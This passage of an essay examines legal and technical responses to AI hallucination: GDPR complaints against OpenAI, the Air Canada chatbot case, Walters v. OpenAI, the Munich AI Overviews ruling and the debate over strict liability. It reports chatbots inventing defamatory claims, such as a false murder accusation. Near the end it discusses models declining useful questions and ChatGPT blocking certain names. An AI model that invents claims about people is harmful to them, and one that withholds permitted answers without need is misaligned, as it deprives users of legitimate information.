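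The 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows why the exact statement matters. Kelly and colleagues contrast OpenAI's formally verified progress on the problem with the elementary failures in their benchmark. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). The proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. The agents may have made many mistakes along the way, but none remains in a proof that passes the computer check.

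But the theorem doesn't cover a fluid with no outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that separate statement in November with heavy use of AI, as Terence Tao (November 2026) described in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...". Someone who reads only that a computer has verified "Navier–Stokes blowup" can't tell which result it is. To find out, a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to read the formal statement. The kernel doesn't check the English summary, so a model could attach a false description to a valid proof.

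Most factual claims have no proof of this kind. Someone could write Adam Kalai's birthday into Lean as an axiom and derive his age from it without error, but Lean's kernel would also accept a wrong date. For facts about the world, a formal system can guarantee only that its conclusions follow from the data, so someone still has to check the data against a record.

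## What laws and courts require

Legal rules on false statements don't set a maximum error rate like the one in reading (b) of the zero target. They require accuracy, reasonable care, disclosure or correction, and they place the duty on different people:

| Rule | Who bears the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | the organisation that controls the data, such as OpenAI | accurate personal data, and every reasonable step to correct errors |
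| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | mainly the developer | an appropriate level of accuracy, disclosed to buyers |
| Defamation law in Georgia, US | the developer, as the alleged publisher | at least reasonable care |
| Negligent misrepresentation in British Columbia | the company that deploys the chatbot | reasonable care |
| German law on business reputation | the company that offers the AI answer | an end to the false statement, whether or not the company was at fault |
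| Rules on court filings | the lawyer or litigant who files | a check of every citation |

### Accuracy of personal data

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date. It also requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what the data are for. Disputes over chatbots are largely about how to reconcile the first requirement, which reads like a target of zero errors, with the second, which reads like a duty of care.

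The Austrian privacy group noyb takes the strict view. Maartje de Graaf, one of its lawyers, argued that a system that can't produce accurate results must not generate data about individuals. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birthday for a public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identified him as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

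OpenAI's difficulty is partly technical, because a model has no stored entry for a birthday that someone could edit. The training text is also hard to search. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a separate complaint about access to data, in which OpenAI told the complainant that it has no index of its training data by person. It can search for an identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of someone. Deleting those mentions might not help anyway, because a base model tends to invent birthdays that are missing from its training text.

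The group's second complaint, from March 2025, concerns a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI had since added web search, and noyb (2025) accepted that this might make a repeat less likely. The group still asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to eliminate inaccurate results. Taken literally, the last request is close to reading (a), and nobody knows how to meet it while still letting the model answer freely.

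Regulators have given some support to the strict view but have not settled the question. A task force of EU regulators concluded that OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate output help users avoid misunderstandings but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

Italy's regulator went further in November 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million. Chiara (2025) lists Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, among the many provisions the regulator found OpenAI had breached. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision because the regulator lacked jurisdiction. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the judges never examined the alleged breaches. The annulment left Europe without a final ruling on whether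 confabulation violates the accuracy principle.

Both noyb complaints ended up with the Irish regulator, because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's list of its cases, the first was still pending about two years and five months after filing, and the second after a year and eight months.

In May 2026, four Canadian regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws in developing and launching ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026) lists accuracy as one of the seven issues they examined. The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. Among other commitments, OpenAI agreed to make clearer how users can contest false information, according to Dataconomy. This is a duty to correct errors, based on the assumption that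 some will occur.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. What counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the rule resembles reading (b) but sets no numerical bound. The disclosure duty may matter more in practice, because a buyer can compare a stated error rate with the system's actual performance.

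Most confabulations fall outside Article 15 because they come from systems the Act doesn't class as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and tools that help judges research the law, but a general chatbot isn't high-risk in itself, and neither is a research tool for lawyers. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

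### A chatbot's refund advice

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a false statement by a company's own chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

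Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

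The chatbot in this case may not have used a language model, although people often cite the case as a ruling on AI hallucination. The conversation took place in November 2022, and Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked. Such a tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. The reasoning is still useful because it doesn't depend on the technology. A company that answers customers' questions has to take reasonable care over the answers, whether a person or software writes them.

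### A radio host and an invented lawsuit

*Walters v. OpenAI* appears to have been the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about gun rights. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary that falsely said the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, without a trial.

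*AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us* (Tedone, 2026) gives three independent reasons for the ruling for OpenAI. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. Warnings were central to the first reason. The judge found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate, as MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports. Riehl also admitted that he hadn't believed the claim, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes as important to the result.

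The second reason is more relevant to a target of zero hallucinations. Walters argued, in effect, that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable merely for operating ChatGPT, which is not how negligence works. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as rejecting the idea that a developer is automatically liable for every hallucination. He also notes that the ruling implies that taking steps to reduce errors rules out "actual malice", which in US defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is.

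Another court could decide a similar case differently. This was one trial court's decision, and the facts were unusually good for OpenAI because only one person read the answer and he didn't believe it. A job applicant whom an employer rejected because of a similar answer would have a much stronger case.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). The claims appeared in an "AI Overview", a generated summary that Google can show above its search links. When someone searched for the name of the publishers' online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and bills for telephone calls that never happened. The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies.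 The first source it listed, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publishers.

German courts have long treated search engines leniently. An operator that only displays links to other people's pages has to act when someone notifies it of an obvious violation, and needn't check pages in advance. The Munich judges decided that this protection didn't apply, for several reasons:

- The overview used its own words and structure, and it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, so it was Google's own statement.
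- Google could check an overview by comparing it with its sources, without having to contact anyone.
- People can use the internet without AI Overviews, whereas they could hardly manage without search engines.
- The victims could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims.

The judges had in mind a check of whether the text is grounded, as in reading (c). That check would have caught the invented connections in this case. Passing it would not always protect Google, because an overview can accurately repeat a false source.

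Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that users' ability to check a statement doesn't excuse the person who makes it. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if everyone had to verify every overview, the feature would lose much of its usefulness.

This doesn't directly contradict *Walters*. In that case, ChatGPT had displayed warnings and the only person who read its output didn't believe it, whereas anyone could have seen the overview, which had no visible warning. In *Moffatt*, too, a link to the right answer was not enough. The cases suggest that a warning helps a developer most when the reader sees it and acts on it, and that a link to a source is a poor substitute.

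The ruling covers specific statements about two companies, and Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. It does not make Google pay for every error. The judges relied on a rule in German law that lets a court order someone to stop a violation without finding fault. The publishers had complained to Google in February, and a similar text was still appearing eight days later. The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains.

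Even so, the order is hard to comply with perfectly. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), Google said that an update had already removed the text, but the court found that this didn't reliably rule out a recurrence. For a system that writes a new answer each time, never repeating a false statement means meeting a zero-error target, though only for that statement. A filter on the final text is probably a safer way to meet that target than further training.

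Google has said it will appeal the ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the same result. He cites a Hamburg ruling about something a chatbot made up and a decision from Hamm that can go to the Federal Court of Justice. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false.

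### Why lawyers face a stricter standard

The strictest standard in practice applies to people who file documents in court. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, including someone without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. This is formally a duty of care, but checking whether a cited case exists takes only a few minutes, so a reasonable inquiry would almost always catch an invented one. The duty therefore comes close to requiring that filings contain no invented cases.

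The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they had abandoned their responsibility to check and then stood by the fake opinions. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London warned that lawyers who fail to check their citations could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a referral to the police.

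Courts are this strict because judges rely on lawyers to describe the law honestly, and an invented case wastes the time of everyone who looks for it. The lawyer is also the last person who can catch the error before it does harm. A lawyer who reads every case meets the standard even with an inaccurate model, but one who trusts an excellent model and reads nothing will eventually fail it.

### The argument over strict liability

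Strict liability would make developers pay for harm from false output however careful they had been. The California judge Roger Traynor made the classic argument for it in a 1944 opinion about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He argued that responsibility should fall on whoever can best reduce the danger, and that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers, while an injured person may be ruined. Much of this applies to AI. OpenAI, unlike Holmen, can change ChatGPT. In 2023, the legal scholar Nina Brown proposed that courts treat defamation by chatbots as product liability, partly because it makes little sense to ask about a chatbot's state of mind.

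The main objection is that developers would respond by making their systems decline useful questions. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI search impossible, but the judges noted that the company had offered no evidence for this.

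A simple example shows why the objection has some merit. Suppose a correct answer is worth €0.50 to the user but earns the company only €0.01, and a wrong answer does €4.50 of harm to someone else. On average, answering does more good than harm if the chance of being right is above 90%. Under strict liability, the company would pay for all the harm but receive little of the benefit, so it would answer only when that chance is above about 99.8% and would withhold some answers worth giving. With no liability, it would answer every question, including those where answering does more harm than good.

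Some evidence supports each side. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had been to prison. Blocking a name prevents the false claim, but it also blocks true information about him and about anyone else called Brian Hood. In the Munich case, however, Google's system gave a more accurate answer without withholding a response, as its later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company.

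Legislators have so far adopted strict liability only in part. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of fault. The victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not harm to reputation. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern, so strict liability for chatbot defamation would face a constitutional obstacle.

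In 2023, law professor Eugene Volokh suggested a middle course: a company that learns of a specific false and damaging statement would have to take reasonable steps to block it. Models would probably decline to answer unnecessarily less often under this rule, since the company would have to act only on statements it knew about. But the rule would help only people who find out what a chatbot has said about them, and a job applicant who never hears back from an employer may not find out.
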